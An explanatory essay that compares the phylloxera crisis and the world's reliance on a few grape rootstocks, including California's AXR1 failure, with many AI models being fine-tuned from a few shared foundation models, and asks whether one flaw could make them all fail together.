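# Phylloxera, American rootstocks and shared foundation models: does building on one base create one common point of failure?

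## Grafted vines, fine-tuned models and the question they share

Phylloxera is a tiny North American insect that feeds on grapevine roots and kills European vines growing on their own roots. It reached France around 1860 and ruined vineyards across the country until growers began grafting European vines onto American roots, which tolerate the insect. Most of the world's vines still grow this way, on a handful of closely related roots. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar arrangement for a different reason. Building a large model from scratch costs so much that few organisations attempt it, so thousands of other developers adapt a finished model to their own use.

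Grafting vines onto a shared rootstock and fine-tuning a shared foundation model both save people a great deal of trouble, but they also make many vines or models depend on one base. This raises the question of whether a single flaw in that base could make them all fail together.

### The grafted vine

A grafted vine consists of two plants that grow as one. The lower plant, called the rootstock, provides the roots, and the upper plant, called the scion, provides the leaves and fruit. Growers graft more than 70 major crops, according to *Rootstock effects on scion phenotypes in a ‘Chambourcin’ experimental vineyard*. One attraction is that breeders can work on the root and the shoot separately. Augstein and Melnyk (2025), in *Modern and historical uses of plant grafting to engineer development, stress tolerance*, note that the common European grape varieties have hardly changed for hundreds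 of years, while many popular rootstocks date from the late 19th or early 20th century.

*Exploring the Impact of Vascular Alignment and Grafting on Grapevine Physiology* (Villa‐Llop, Buesa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Spanish nursery makes grafted vines. In winter the staff cut dormant wood, taking a piece with one bud for the scion and a piece 38 to 40 centimetres long, which they strip of buds, for the rootstock. They soak the wood for a day, and in early spring they join the pieces with a foot-driven machine that cuts an interlocking notch. They seal the join with wax and keep the plants warm and humid for about 20 days. Then they dip the base in rooting hormone, plant the vines in a nursery field for one growing season, dig them up after leaf fall and inspect them.

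The join heals much as a wound does. Both plants grow callus, a soft repair tissue, until the two masses meet. A layer of dividing cells then forms, and new vessels connect the plants, as *Mechanisms Underlying Graft Union Formation and Rootstock Scion Interaction in Horticultural Plants* describes. Water, sugar, hormones, proteins and short-lived genetic messages can then cross the join, but the genes stay where they were, apart from some exchange of DNA between cells right at the junction. According to *Overview of EFSA and European national authorities’ scientific opinions*, a survey of European regulators' views on gene technology, even a genetically modified rootstock does not pass its altered DNA to the leaves, fruit or seeds above it. A Tempranillo bud grafted onto an American root therefore still produces Tempranillo grapes.

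Nurseries multiply a rootstock from cuttings, so all the vines on one rootstock variety have, for practical purposes, genetically identical roots. Augstein and Melnyk observe that resistance to soil pests appears to lie mostly in the root, though in a few cases the whole plant becomes hardier. Two vineyards may therefore grow very different grapes and still rely on copies of the same root to resist these pests.

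### The base model

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. The NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs.

The long and expensive first stage is pretraining. Developers give the model an exercise that a computer can set and mark by itself, such as predicting the next word of a text or filling in a missing one. Because nobody has to label the examples by hand, the developers can use enormous quantities of ordinary text. The product is a base model, also known as a foundation model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, define it as any model trained on broad data that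 people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself but serves as the common basis for many others. (The NTIA reserves the term for models with tens of billions of parameters; the wider sense is the useful one here.)

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on discharge letters, for instance. Training starts from the pretrained weights and shifts them, so the result keeps much of what pretraining produced. A derivative is any model that somebody makes from a base model's weights, and fine-tuning is only one way to make it. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of AI models, lets uploaders name the base of each model, and its documentation, Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, recognises four relations:

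- a fine-tune;
- an adapter, which is a small set of added weights trained while the base model's own weights stay fixed;
- a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory;
- a merge, which combines two or more existing models.

A developer can also steer the base model with written instructions, so that the product contains the base model with its weights unchanged. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, falls outside the definition of a derivative because no weights pass between the models.

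### Failing together and failing often

Suppose several carmakers buy the same brake part from one supplier, and the part cracks in severe cold. Nobody notices for years, until a hard winter causes brakes to fail in cars of different makes in the same week. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from a cause they share. Bommasani and colleagues use a similar example, a faulty part in many cars or airplanes, to explain what a flaw in a foundation model could do.

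The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies four strict criteria when it records common-cause failures. Two or more components must fail, or have defects that would have made them fail on demand. The failures must occur close enough together in time to put the success of the system's task in doubt. They must result from a single shared cause, through some mechanism that couples the components, and they must lie within the component as the analysts have defined it. Under the first criterion, a hidden defect counts even before the component is needed. A vine on a vulnerable root likewise has such a defect before the insect reaches it.

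Common-mode failure is a separate risk from poor quality, and a better rootstock can increase it. Suppose ten vineyards grow on ten different rootstocks, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing within 30 years, for unrelated reasons. On average one vineyard fails, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Suppose every grower then switches to the same better rootstock, which has only a 5 per cent chance of failing, but from a cause that would strike all ten vineyards. The average loss falls by half, so the switch is sensible for each grower, but the chance that the region loses all ten vineyards rises to one in twenty.

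The same holds for software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, observe that even if an algorithm is more accurate on individual cases, everyone who uses it can fail together when conditions become unfavorable to it.

One way to measure the coincidence apart from the quality comes from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. They take the observed rate at which every system fails the same person, and divide it by the rate to expect if the systems failed independently:

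H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …]

If two employers use screening programs that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants, and the errors are independent, both employers will wrongly reject the same 1 per cent of applicants, and H equals 1. If they use the same program on the same applications, both will wrongly reject the same 10 per cent, and H equals 10. If the vendor then cuts the program's error rate to 5 per cent, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but H rises to 20, because two independent programs with that error rate would both wrongly reject only 0.25 per cent of applicants. Accuracy and H can therefore rise together, so high accuracy is weak evidence that errors will not coincide.

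### How the comparison entered AI

A monoculture is a population whose members are so alike that one cause can harm most of them. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can spread through a field of one crop. Computer security specialists adopted the analogy early, and in 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan called it a mainstay of that field's literature. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale had also applied it to finance, comparing the converging methods of credit assessment before the financial crisis to a farm vulnerable to one unexpected bug.

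Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the idea to algorithms that screen job and loan applicants. They used "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They asked whether a monoculture could do harm without a shock, whereas the farming analogy suggests that it does well in ordinary years and badly after a shock. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates, and each can use either its own judgement or a shared, more accurate ranking.

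Later the same year, Bommasani and colleagues applied this concern to foundation models, calling it "homogenization" and warning of "single points of failure". They describe three steps. Machine learning let many applications use one kind of learning algorithm, deep learning let them use one network design, and foundation models let them share the model itself. By 2021, almost all leading language systems descended from a few models such as BERT and T5. The vineyard comparison is relevant to the last step because developers who start from the same weights share any flaws in those weights, not just a method, as they would if they only used the same network design.

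Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper on repeated rejection loosened the definition of monoculture to include systems that are merely similar because they share training data or a base model. It also put forward a testable claim, the component-sharing hypothesis, that if deployed systems share components, more people will experience failure from all of them. More recently, the worry has spread to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists security holes, biases and breakdowns among the dangers shared by agents built on a few similar models, and says overlapping training data may make matters worse.

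A grafted vineyard is a closer analogy for models fine-tuned from one base than a field of a single crop, where the plants are visibly the same from root to tip. In a grafted vineyard, different grape varieties can grow on the same rootstock. Similarly, models derived from one base may write legal summaries, computer code or bedtime stories, with little on the surface to suggest a common origin.

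### Four conditions

A closer likeness can still mislead. For a shared base to become a common point of failure, four things have to be true together:

1. Many units share one part.
2. The part has a flaw.
3. The flaw still works in each unit.
4. Something triggers the flaw in many units before people can replace them.

A region could grow all its vines on one rootstock for a century without loss if the rootstock had no weakness that a local pest could exploit. Writers on monoculture often establish only the first condition and assume the rest. The second condition is also the hardest to check in advance, because a flaw shows no sign until something triggers it.

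The third condition can be measured by the inheritance rate, which is the share of a base model's derivatives in which a given flaw of the base still operates. Once a flaw exists, the share of models that fail together is the product of the remaining quantities. Suppose 60 per cent of the models in some trade share a base, the flaw still works in half of those, and a trigger reaches 40 per cent of the affected models before anyone repairs them. Then 12 per cent of the trade's models fail together. These figures are invented, but they show that a large shared base is not enough to cause a large common failure, because the result is close to zero if either of the other two numbers is.

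The fourth condition concerns whether the trigger spreads faster than the repair, and both speeds differ greatly between vines and models. An insect has to travel from one vineyard to the next, while a harmful text can reach thousands of models in a day. A grower replacing vines waits about a year for the nursery alone, but a model's owner may be able to install a corrected file in an afternoon. The owner first has to hear of the fix and choose to use it, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that there is no way to ensure downstream developers do so when a model's weights are openly released. The following sections test each of the four conditions for both vineyards and models.

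An obvious objection to the whole comparison concerns the third condition. Grafting doesn't change the root's genes, so if an insect can kill a certain rootstock, no choice of scion will fix that. Fine-tuning does change the weights that contain a model's flaw, and might remove the flaw in the process. A fine-tuned model would then be more like a newly bred vine than a grafted one.

The literature that introduced the comparison does not settle this objection. Bommasani and colleagues write in their summary that all adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. They are more careful in a later chapter on the ethics of scale, where they call for research into how far similar training data causes uniform failures in derivatives, and allow that developers might eliminate a bad behaviour during each adaptation. Fine-tuning or combining models may also disable safeguards that the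 original developer built in, a risk that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also raises, so a derivative could lose a protection and keep the flaw. Which of these happens, and how often, has to be measured, and researchers have now tested enough derivatives to check the objection.

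## How American roots saved European vines

European vineyards failed together before they shared a rootstock. French growers in the 1860s kept many grape varieties, nearly all on their own roots. They had known how to graft vines for centuries, but *Grafting, the most sustainable way to control phylloxera over 150 years* (Ollat, Yobrégat and colleagues, 2024) notes that they seldom did so, because cuttings of the European vine root so easily. Growing many varieties did not protect a region, because they all belonged to one species, *Vitis vinifera*, which had evolved without phylloxera and whose roots had no defence against it.

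### How phylloxera kills a vine

Phylloxera is a relative of the aphids, so small that the people who first found it on French roots used a magnifying glass. According to *Grape Phylloxera Genetic Structure Reveals Root–Leaf Migration within Commercial Vineyards*, a larva pushes its stylet, a needle-like mouthpart, into the plant and sucks sap from the soft tissue. Substances that probably come from its saliva make nearby cells concentrate starch and amino acids, which feed the insect. It stays in place for the rest of its life, a month or two, moulting four times and then laying eggs without mating until it dies.

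One adult phylloxera can lay up to 360 eggs, and the cycle repeats three to ten times in a growing season. If every egg survived and bred at that rate, one female would have more than 46 million descendants in the third generation. Far fewer survive, but this rate of reproduction helps explain how a few insects on an imported plant could infest a district.

*Population Structure, Diversity and Reproductive Mode of the Grape Phylloxera* (Lund, Riaz and Walker, 2017) describes two kinds of swelling that the insect causes on vine roots. Feeding on young root tips produces small hooked galls, called nodosities. Feeding on older, woody roots produces larger swellings, called tuberosities, which eventually deform and crack. Soil fungi and bacteria enter through the damaged tissue, the roots rot, the crop shrinks and the vine finally dies. The insects also drain sugars that the vine needs for growth,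 but these infections are much of what kills it.

Legros (2005), in *Les Américanistes du Languedoc*, a history of the growers who championed American vines, writes that phylloxera killed French vines in two or three years. Ollat and colleagues report that ungrafted vines planted in infested ground today decline more slowly, showing symptoms after three or four years and becoming unproductive or dying within ten.

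American vines survive phylloxera because they evolved alongside it. According to Tello and Forneck (2019), in *Use of DNA Markers for Grape Phylloxera Population and Evolutionary Genetics*, some are fully resistant and form no galls, some are partly resistant and form few, and some are tolerant, carrying many galls without apparent harm. For a rootstock, the location of the galls matters as much as their number. Lund and colleagues explain that the insect can feed on the leaves and young root tips of resistant American species, but not on the main roots, where feeding is destructive. A vine can grow new root tips but can't easily replace the main roots, which hold it up and supply it with water.

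### The outbreak in France

American vines had been arriving in France for decades as curiosities for botanical gardens and private collections. Imports grew after 1851, when powdery mildew, a fungal disease, spread through French vineyards and people found that American species resisted it. By 1856 Henri Marès, a landowner from Montpellier, had published a way to control the mildew with sulphur, but nurserymen kept importing vines, hoping to find resistant varieties, and phylloxera travelled on the plants.

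In 1863 vines began to die at Pujaut, in the south-eastern department of Gard, close to a nursery that imported American vines. Léo Laliman, a grower who had kept American vines for several years, observed another outbreak near Bordeaux in 1867. In *Major Outbreaks in the Nineteenth Century Shaped Grape Phylloxera Contemporary Genetic Structure*, Tello, Mammerler and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of more than 1,100 phylloxera insects from Europe. They concluded that the insects descend from at least two introductions from North America, which fits the record of separate outbreaks.

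In *The genome sequence of the grape phylloxera provides insights into the evolution*, Rispe, Legeai and colleagues (2020) traced the main source of Europe's phylloxera to the upper Mississippi basin, where the insects feed on a wild vine, *Vitis riparia*. French growers used the roots of this same species to help rescue their vineyards.

By 1868 the losses near the Rhône were so serious that growers asked the agricultural society of the Hérault, the department around Montpellier, for help. The society sent its chairman Gaston Bazille, the botanist Jules-Émile Planchon and the nurseryman Félix Sahut. On 15 July they pulled up roots at Saint-Martin-de-Crau and found swarms of tiny yellow insects. They warned that Provence would have no vines left in ten years unless someone quickly found a remedy. Count Paul de Gasparin replied in a farming journal that he doubted these "poor little creatures"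 had killed the vines. Researchers needed several more years to establish that the insects caused the decline and were not a consequence of it.

The infestation moved west by 12 to 15 kilometres a year. It had reached 45 French departments by 1880, 69 by 1894 and every wine region by 1900, with Champagne the last. Within 20 years, phylloxera had destroyed about 1 million of the 2.4 million hectares of vines that France had in 1874 and infected another 0.6 million, according to Ollat and colleagues. Tello and colleagues similarly put the destruction at about 40 per cent of French vines. Wine production stayed below half its normal level from 1879 to 1892. Some estimates put the total cost above the indemnity that France paid Germany after the war of 1870.

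Phylloxera spread slowly, taking almost four decades to get from the first dead vines to the last region it infested. The losses were so large because finding and planting resistant vines was even slower. In 1863 nobody had a resistant plant known to work in French soil, let alone enough of them to replant a department.

### Remedies that worked in some places

The government set up a national phylloxera commission in 1870 and offered a prize for a cure. In 1874 it raised the prize to 300,000 francs, enough to buy a 30-hectare wine estate with its cellar and house. The Hérault's own commission received more than 600 proposals, including one to drive the insects off with fumes from horses' hooves, and tested more than 300. Nobody won the prize, though three methods that growers tried did protect vines under the right conditions.

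Carbon disulphide is a toxic liquid that people already used against weevils. In 1869 the chemist Paul Thénard tried it on vines near Bordeaux, but he got the dose wrong, and the failure delayed its use until 1873. Workers injected it into the soil around the roots with hand-held spikes, supplied by tanks, pipes and steam engines. Too small a dose left the insects alive, and too large a dose killed the vine. The treatment was also dangerous to the workers and so expensive that it mainly suited estates whose wine sold for high prices, but the national commission promoted and subsidised it. Ollat and colleagues report that chemical treatment, with carbon disulphide or a related potassium compound, protected up to 70,000 hectares.

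Winter flooding suffocated the insects. Legros (2012), in *Sol et phylloxéra*, a study of soils' role in the crisis, explains that the water had to cover the ground for about 40 days. The insects survived 20 days of flooding, while more than 50 could harm the dormant vines and would certainly ruin the grower. The land had to be flat and hold water, and it needed a river or canal nearby, earth banks around each plot and often a steam pump. Some growers bankrupted themselves flooding soil that was too coarse. The method covered more than 37,000 hectares in Languedoc and around Bordeaux, although Legros estimates that it could have been used on 200,000.

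Sand protected vines without any treatment, because loose grains shift and the insect can't travel through them. In 1882 a physician, Eugène Azam, compared it to a mouse trying to cross a heap of beans. Sylvain Espitalier, a grower in the Camargue, had worked out by 1874 that sand protected vines. He then tried pouring 80 litres of it around each vine on his heavier land, which took enormous labour and had mixed results. It made more sense to plant vineyards where the soil was already sandy, so investors levelled dunes and drained salt marsh along the Mediterranean. One harvest there was said to repay the price of the land for those who bought early enough. But the soil had to be at least 80 per cent sand, and in most accounts nearer 95, and France has little such soil that is free of salt.

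At their peak, chemicals and flooding together protected about 107,000 hectares, less than 5 per cent of the vineyard area of 1874. Both also left the vines as vulnerable as before, so insects that survived or arrived from a neighbour's land could infest them again.

### American vines for American wine

Laliman told a wine congress at Beaune in November 1869 that his American vines stood intact among his ravaged French ones. The simplest response was to plant American vines and make wine from their grapes. Growers in Languedoc preferred this option between 1877 and 1881, so they chose varieties that Americans already grew for their fruit.

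The results were poor. Many of the varieties came from *Vitis labrusca*, whose wine has a strong "foxy" flavour that critics compared to fox urine and others to raspberries. Breeders crossed American and European vines, hoping to combine sound roots with good fruit, but they mostly got heavy crops that made mediocre wine. Noah, a popular cross between two American species, produced plenty of strong wine, but growers could sell it only for distillation, and drinkers believed it caused madness.

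*V. labrusca* was also a doubtful choice for rootstock. Tello and Forneck class it as tolerant of heavy galling, whereas Alexis Millardet, a botanist at Bordeaux who ranked the American species in the 1870s, judged it too sensitive to use. The American vines that made the best wine were not the most resistant to phylloxera, so growers who wanted both qualities in one plant had to compromise. Grafting let them choose the root and the fruit separately.

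### Why grafting won

Bazille made the first known trial on American roots in 1871. Laliman had given him two pieces of American cane, which arrived in poor condition. Bazille kept them alive by grafting them onto a French vine, then rooted them and used them as rootstocks. Legros stresses that Bazille did this out of curiosity and did not realize he had found the answer. In his articles before 1878, Bazille wrote about chemical treatments and did not mention the trial.

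Planchon found better evidence on an official mission to the United States in 1873. He confirmed that the American and French insects were the same and saw that some American vines resisted them. But in 1877 he was still defending American vines mainly as fruit producers, because many experimental grafts were failing. Growers had joined scions and rootstocks almost at random, without knowing which pairs were compatible.

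Some opponents feared that foreign roots would spoil the wine, and trials had to disprove this. Others disliked relying on America, where the pest had come from. Grafting also required growers to pull up every vine and wait for new ones to bear, which few could afford after years of lost harvests. The early converts, known as "Américanistes", were therefore mostly wealthy landowners. Small growers petitioned officials for free plants.

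The strongest objection was that imported vines could carry phylloxera into clean districts, which was how it had reached France. Laws of 1878 and 1879 restricted the movement of American vines into uninfested areas and excluded them from public grants. Ollat and colleagues count the long controversy over American vines among the causes of slow replanting. Legros, however, regards the law of July 1878 as a relaxation on the whole, because it replaced varying restrictions imposed by local prefects. These accounts are compatible. Quarantine made sense mainly where it could still keep the insect out, so a law that distinguished clean districts from infested ones could hold back grafting in the clean districts and help it in the others.

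Millardet identified which roots growers should choose. Working with a grower near Montpellier, he found that resistance varied among wild American species, that offspring could inherit it and that growing conditions affected it. He singled out *V. riparia* and *Vitis rupestris*, which had highly resistant roots and also rooted and grafted well. Their tiny grapes were useless for wine, but growers needed only their roots. From 1881 growers in Languedoc planted *V. riparia* on a large scale.

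The trade in plants was chaotic. Thieves emptied nurseries by the cartload at night, and swindlers sold plane tree twigs as American vines. Sellers used different names for the same rootstock, so a grower could spend his last money on a rootstock that had already ruined his neighbours. Botanists at the agricultural school in Montpellier identified plants for growers, and the school used money from the department to multiply good rootstocks and give them away.

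*Phylloxera and other diseases of the grape-vine*, which New Zealand's Department of Agriculture published in 1891, summarizes an official French report on the spread of American vines. France had 8,904 hectares of them in 1881, 52,777 in 1884 and 299,801 in 1889, a 34-fold increase in eight years. These figures cover American vines of every kind, but by then most growers were grafting French varieties onto them. An 1887 law encouraged replanting by exempting new vineyards in ravaged departments from land tax for four years.

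Chemicals and flooding still protected about 97,000 hectares in 1889, but they had reached the limits of suitable land and of what growers could afford, while grafting could continue to spread. In the Hérault, growers had grafted half the vineyard by 1884 and 85 per cent by 1888. The national commission, which had long supported chemicals, recommended grafting that same year.

### Failure on chalk

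The new roots soon failed in another way. From 1878 observers noticed American vines turning yellow and growing weakly in certain soils. Lime in the soil caused this yellowing, known as chlorosis, by preventing the vines from taking up the iron they need to make their green pigment. The observers instead blamed wet summers, great heat, shallow ground or poor resistance to phylloxera. European vines tolerate lime so well that growers had never had to think about it, and nobody selecting the first American rootstocks had tested for it.

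By the mid-1880s the cause was clear. Growers in the chalky country around Cognac had to uproot vines they had just planted and start again, many still in debt for the first replanting.

This was an early common-mode failure of grafted vineyards, and phylloxera had no part in it. The new roots resisted phylloxera but were vulnerable to lime, which people overlooked because the old roots had never had that weakness. The damage was limited because only vineyards on lime-rich soil suffered, and because chlorosis reduces the crop long before it kills the vine, so growers had a few years to find a different root.

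Breeders first tried crossing *V. riparia* and *V. rupestris* with the lime-tolerant European vine. The crosses were not resistant enough to phylloxera. A century later the French vine researcher Denis Boubals explained that resistance in these two species is largely recessive, so first-generation hybrids tend not to show it. (AXR1, the rootstock that later failed in California, is a cross between *V. rupestris* and the European vine.)

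Growers' organisations then pressed the government to send someone to look for wild American vines growing on chalk, and helped to pay for the journey. Pierre Viala, a young professor from Montpellier, landed in New York on 5 June 1887 and travelled for six months. The north-east disappointed him because rain had washed the lime out of the soil above the limestone, so a healthy vine there was no evidence that it could tolerate lime. In dry Texas, where phylloxera was native, the nurseryman Thomas Volney Munson helped him find vigorous vines in soil full of lime. Viala recommended three species, of which *Vitis berlandieri* proved the most useful.

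*V. berlandieri* was already in France. Planchon had described it in 1880, and some nurseries had begun to distribute it. Viala provided evidence of what the plant was good for. But its cuttings hardly root, so breeders had to cross it with vines that root easily. Millardet had already made one such hybrid, 41 B, from *V. berlandieri* and a European table grape. The hybrid was resistant despite its European parent, which fits Boubals's finding that resistance from *V. berlandieri* is partly dominant. Louis Ravaz, a former student at Montpellier, tested hundreds of hybrids at Cognac from 1888, and within ten years growers there had rootstocks that suited the chalk.

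The table shows the trade-offs between the species, based on Legros, Ollat and colleagues, and Tello and Forneck. "Active lime" is the fine, reactive part of a soil's lime.

| Species | Roots under phylloxera attack | Lime | Rooting from cuttings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V. vinifera* (European) | Highly vulnerable | Tolerates it well | Easy |
| *V. riparia* | Highly resistant | Up to 6% active lime | Easy |
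| *V. rupestris* | Highly resistant | Up to 14% active lime | Easy |
| *V. berlandieri* | Highly resistant | Tolerates it well | Very poor |

No species in the table has every desirable trait, which is why breeders turned to hybrids, many of which growers still plant.

### Living with the insect

In 1893 the French harvest reached 50 million hectolitres for the first time since 1879, and growers had almost finished replanting by the First World War. But France had only 1.65 million hectares of vines in 1908, down from 2.37 million in 1875, and many local varieties disappeared with the abandoned land.

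The American plants that growers imported for replanting also brought downy mildew, another American disease, which Planchon and Millardet observed near Bordeaux in 1878. Ollat and colleagues link the replanting to the wide spread of grapevine fanleaf virus as well, because nurseries were propagating huge numbers of plants, some from contaminated ground.

Phylloxera never left, but grafting keeps vines productive while the insect lives among them. Tello and colleagues collected 59 root-feeding phylloxera from rootstocks in working Swiss vineyards. Ungrafted vines remain in danger even in places that have seen no serious damage for decades. According to UMC, the association of Champagne houses, growers planted European vines on their own roots at Ambonnay and Cramant in 1957 as an experiment, and phylloxera attacked them within a few years. In ordinary soil, a grafted vineyard is therefore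 safe only as long as its rootstock continues to resist the insect.

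## How few rootstocks carry the world's vines, and why AXR1 failed

More than 80 per cent of the world's vineyards now grow grafted vines, according to Ollat and colleagues. The exceptions include Cyprus, which phylloxera has not reached, and Armenia and Washington State, where climate and farming practice limit the insect. Nurseries sell about 50 rootstocks, but growers plant only a few widely. Gautier, Cookson and colleagues, in *Influence of the three main genetic backgrounds of grapevine rootstocks*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the world's European vines grow on fewer than ten genotypes, or genetically distinct plants. The estimate draws on works published between 1988 and 2016, so it is rough and not recent.

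French records are more exact. FranceAgriMer's *État du parc de vignes-mères de porte-greffes* (2024), a report by the state agency for farm products, puts the number of grafts nurseries made in 2024 at 174.2 million. Five rootstocks supplied 66 per cent of them, and ten supplied 91 per cent. The table lists the eight most used and how much each one's leading clone contributed. A clone is a line of vines that nurseries multiplied from one selected plant of the variety.

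| Rootstock | Grafts in 2024 (millions) | Share of all French grafts | Leading clone's share of the variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO4 | 42.0 | 24% | 71% |
| 110 Richter | 26.1 | 15% | 28% |
| 3309 Couderc | 18.0 | 10% | 58% |
| Fercal | 17.4 | 10% | 100% |
| 140 Ruggeri | 11.8 | 7% | 85% |
| Gravesac | 11.7 | 7% | 100% |
| 41 B | 10.3 | 6% | 69% |
| 1103 Paulsen | 10.2 | 6% | 71% |

One clone of SO4 alone supplied 29.9 million roots, about 17 per cent of the national total.

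The concentration has hardly changed in two decades. Nurseries take their cuttings from fields of mother vines, and FranceAgriMer's *Congrès FFPV 23 octobre 2025* (2025) gives the area of these fields by variety. The five leading rootstocks occupied 67 per cent of that area in 2003 and 64 per cent in 2025. Both sets of figures describe new plants, but a vineyard stands for decades. INAO, which oversees protected wine names in France, lets growers choose whether to record each plot's rootstock, so official records of the rootstocks in existing vineyards are incomplete.

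Many of the leading rootstocks are also close relatives. *Genetic diversity and parentage analysis of grape rootstocks* used DNA markers to identify the parents of 36 rootstocks. It traced 39 per cent of the genetic background of the rootstocks analysed to three individual plants: *Vitis berlandieri* Resseguier 2, *V. riparia* Gloire de Montpellier and *V. rupestris* du Lot (known in California as St. George). Resseguier 2 is the mother of 14 commercial rootstocks, nine of which are full siblings fathered by Gloire de Montpellier.

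Sibling rootstocks inherit different mixtures of the same parents' genes, so an insect that overcomes one may or may not overcome the others. Planting ten related rootstocks therefore spreads the risk less well than planting ten unrelated ones, but better than planting only one.

### What a cutting copies

A cutting is a length of cane that grows its own roots. Its new cells come from ordinary cell division, which copies the mother vine's chromosomes without mixing them with another plant's. A seed combines genes from two parents, so a seedling of a resistant vine may lack some of the genes that made its parent resistant. Growers prefer cuttings because they are more predictable. Small mutations build up over the years, so clones of one variety can differ slightly, but practically every copy will share any weakness in the original plant.

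Relying on cuttings also helped narrow the choice of parents. North America has about 30 species of wild vine, but only *V. riparia* and *V. rupestris* root easily from dormant wood, according to ACENOLOGIA's *History of grape rootstocks*. Breeders relied on these two and the lime-tolerant *V. berlandieri*. Gautier and colleagues report that all 83 rootstocks in use in Europe descend from at least one of the three. Breeders had created hundreds of rootstocks by the 1920s, then paid the subject little attention for about 70 years.

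A cutting can also carry whatever infects the mother vine, and replanting Europe's vineyards spread grapevine fanleaf virus this way. Ollat and colleagues report that American species and grafted vines are very susceptible to the virus, whereas European vines on their own roots tolerate it quite well. Grafting therefore protected vines from phylloxera but made many of them more vulnerable to fanleaf. Ungrafted vines can have virus problems too, and viruses cause heavy losses in Australia, where most vines still grow on their own roots.

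Marguerit (2025) reports that vines infected with fanleaf virus lose 27 per cent of their yield and that 75 per cent of them show no symptoms, so a nursery can't rely on inspecting its mother vines by eye. A dagger nematode, a microscopic worm that feeds on roots, then spreads the virus from vine to vine through the soil.

Planting several rootstocks gives limited protection from an infection of this kind. A grower might buy three varieties and get the same virus with all of them if the nursery raised their mother vines on the same contaminated ground. France has 2,045 hectares of rootstock mother vines, and 968 of them are in the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region. Nearly all of this area is officially certified, but a disease that inspectors missed there could reach growers across the country.

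### How California came to depend on AXR1

The French breeder Victor Ganzin created AXR1 in 1879 by crossing the European wine grape Aramon with an American *V. rupestris* vine called Ganzin.

Twight (1903), in *Resistant Vines and Their Hybrids*, a bulletin for California's growers, wrote that AXR1 and a sister vine did "splendidly" in certain clay soils common in the state. The bulletin also reprinted advice from Frederic Bioletti of the University of California on judging resistance, which French researchers scored from 0 to 20. Bioletti told growers to reject any vine that scored 13 or less, but the bulletin's table of scores did not include AXR1. He explained that a weaker root might carry a good vineyard for some years, but the vines would decline as they aged. He gave the example of Lenoir, a rootstock that had once borne well in the south of France but by then needed injections of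 carbon disulphide to keep it alive.

Observers in France, Sicily and South Africa all recorded that phylloxera could damage AXR1, according to *Phylloxera vastatrix*, GuildSomm's history of the pest for wine professionals. Bioletti repeated the point for Californians in 1921. *AxR 1*, an entry in the wein.plus wine glossary, reports that France abandoned the rootstock in 1903.

California still recommended AXR1. Lider (1958), in *Phylloxera-resistant grape rootstocks for the coastal valleys of California*, statistically surveyed rootstock trials in the state. St. George, the most popular commercial rootstock, was not the best suited to the conditions tested, and AXR1 was generally the most vigorous and productive. The trials had run for a long time, and many people took the results as evidence that AXR1 resisted phylloxera in California, despite its record in Europe. Albert Winkler, a leading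 Californian viticulturist, and others argued that growers should not choose a rootstock on phylloxera resistance alone.

The argument had some merit, because growers earn money from grapes and St. George was known for setting its fruit unevenly. But a weakness to phylloxera may take far longer to appear than vigour, which shows within a few seasons. Andrew Walker, a grape breeder at the University of California, Davis, told GuildSomm that a vine can take 10 to 20 years to die after phylloxera infests it. Researchers could therefore record many good harvests in a trial of a rootstock that would later fail.

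GuildSomm estimates that growers planted AXR1 in 60 to 70 per cent of new vineyards throughout the wine boom of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1980, AXR1 and St. George were the only rootstocks in use in Napa County, according to Downie in *Host Plant Resistance Reduces Fumigant Use*, a summary by a scientist at California's pesticide regulator.

AXR1's tolerance of clay made matters worse. Phylloxera does the most harm in heavy clay, and the University of California pest guideline *Grape Phylloxera* lists Napa and Sonoma among the counties with such soil. AXR1, which Twight had praised for growing well in clay, was therefore planted where its resistance mattered most.

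### The vines fail

Phylloxera became a problem again in northern California around 1980. In 1983 Jeffrey Granett, an entomologist at UC Davis, identified insects attacking AXR1 in Napa and Sonoma and classed them as a new strain, which he called type B. The university did not formally advise against AXR1 until 1989.

UC IPM estimates that an infested patch in a vineyard grows two- to fourfold each year. At those rates, a patch would have become between 64 and about 4,000 times as large in the six years from 1983 to 1989, if the vineyard was big enough. Early infestations are also easy to miss because they look like a few weak vines. Phylloxera dies out on a declining plant, so somebody who digs up the sickest vine may find hardly any insects on it.

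According to GuildSomm, about 50,000 acres (20,000 hectares) needed replanting by the end of the decade, at a total cost of over $1 billion. Estimates from the time agree fairly well. EPPO's *Serious outbreak of Viteus vitifoliae in California*, a notice from the European plant protection organisation based on a 1992 newspaper report, forecast that growers would replace 70 per cent of the 28,000 hectares in Napa and Sonoma for about $1 billion, and that the grape supply would fall by 30 to 40 per cent over the following years. Vic Motto, a wine industry consultant, told The Independent that two-thirds of the vineyards would be replanted, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

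PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's reference entry *Viteus vitifoliae (grapevine phylloxera)* gives a lower figure of over $500 million, taken from a paper published in 1994, when much of the work was still to be done. Downie reports that AXR1 was still the dominant rootstock in Napa in 1997, although by then growers were also using 11 others.

The damage stayed largely within the northern coastal regions. In the hot Central Valley, where California grows most of its table grapes and many of its wine grapes, the soil is sandy and phylloxera does poorly. Growers there had not adopted AXR1 as widely.

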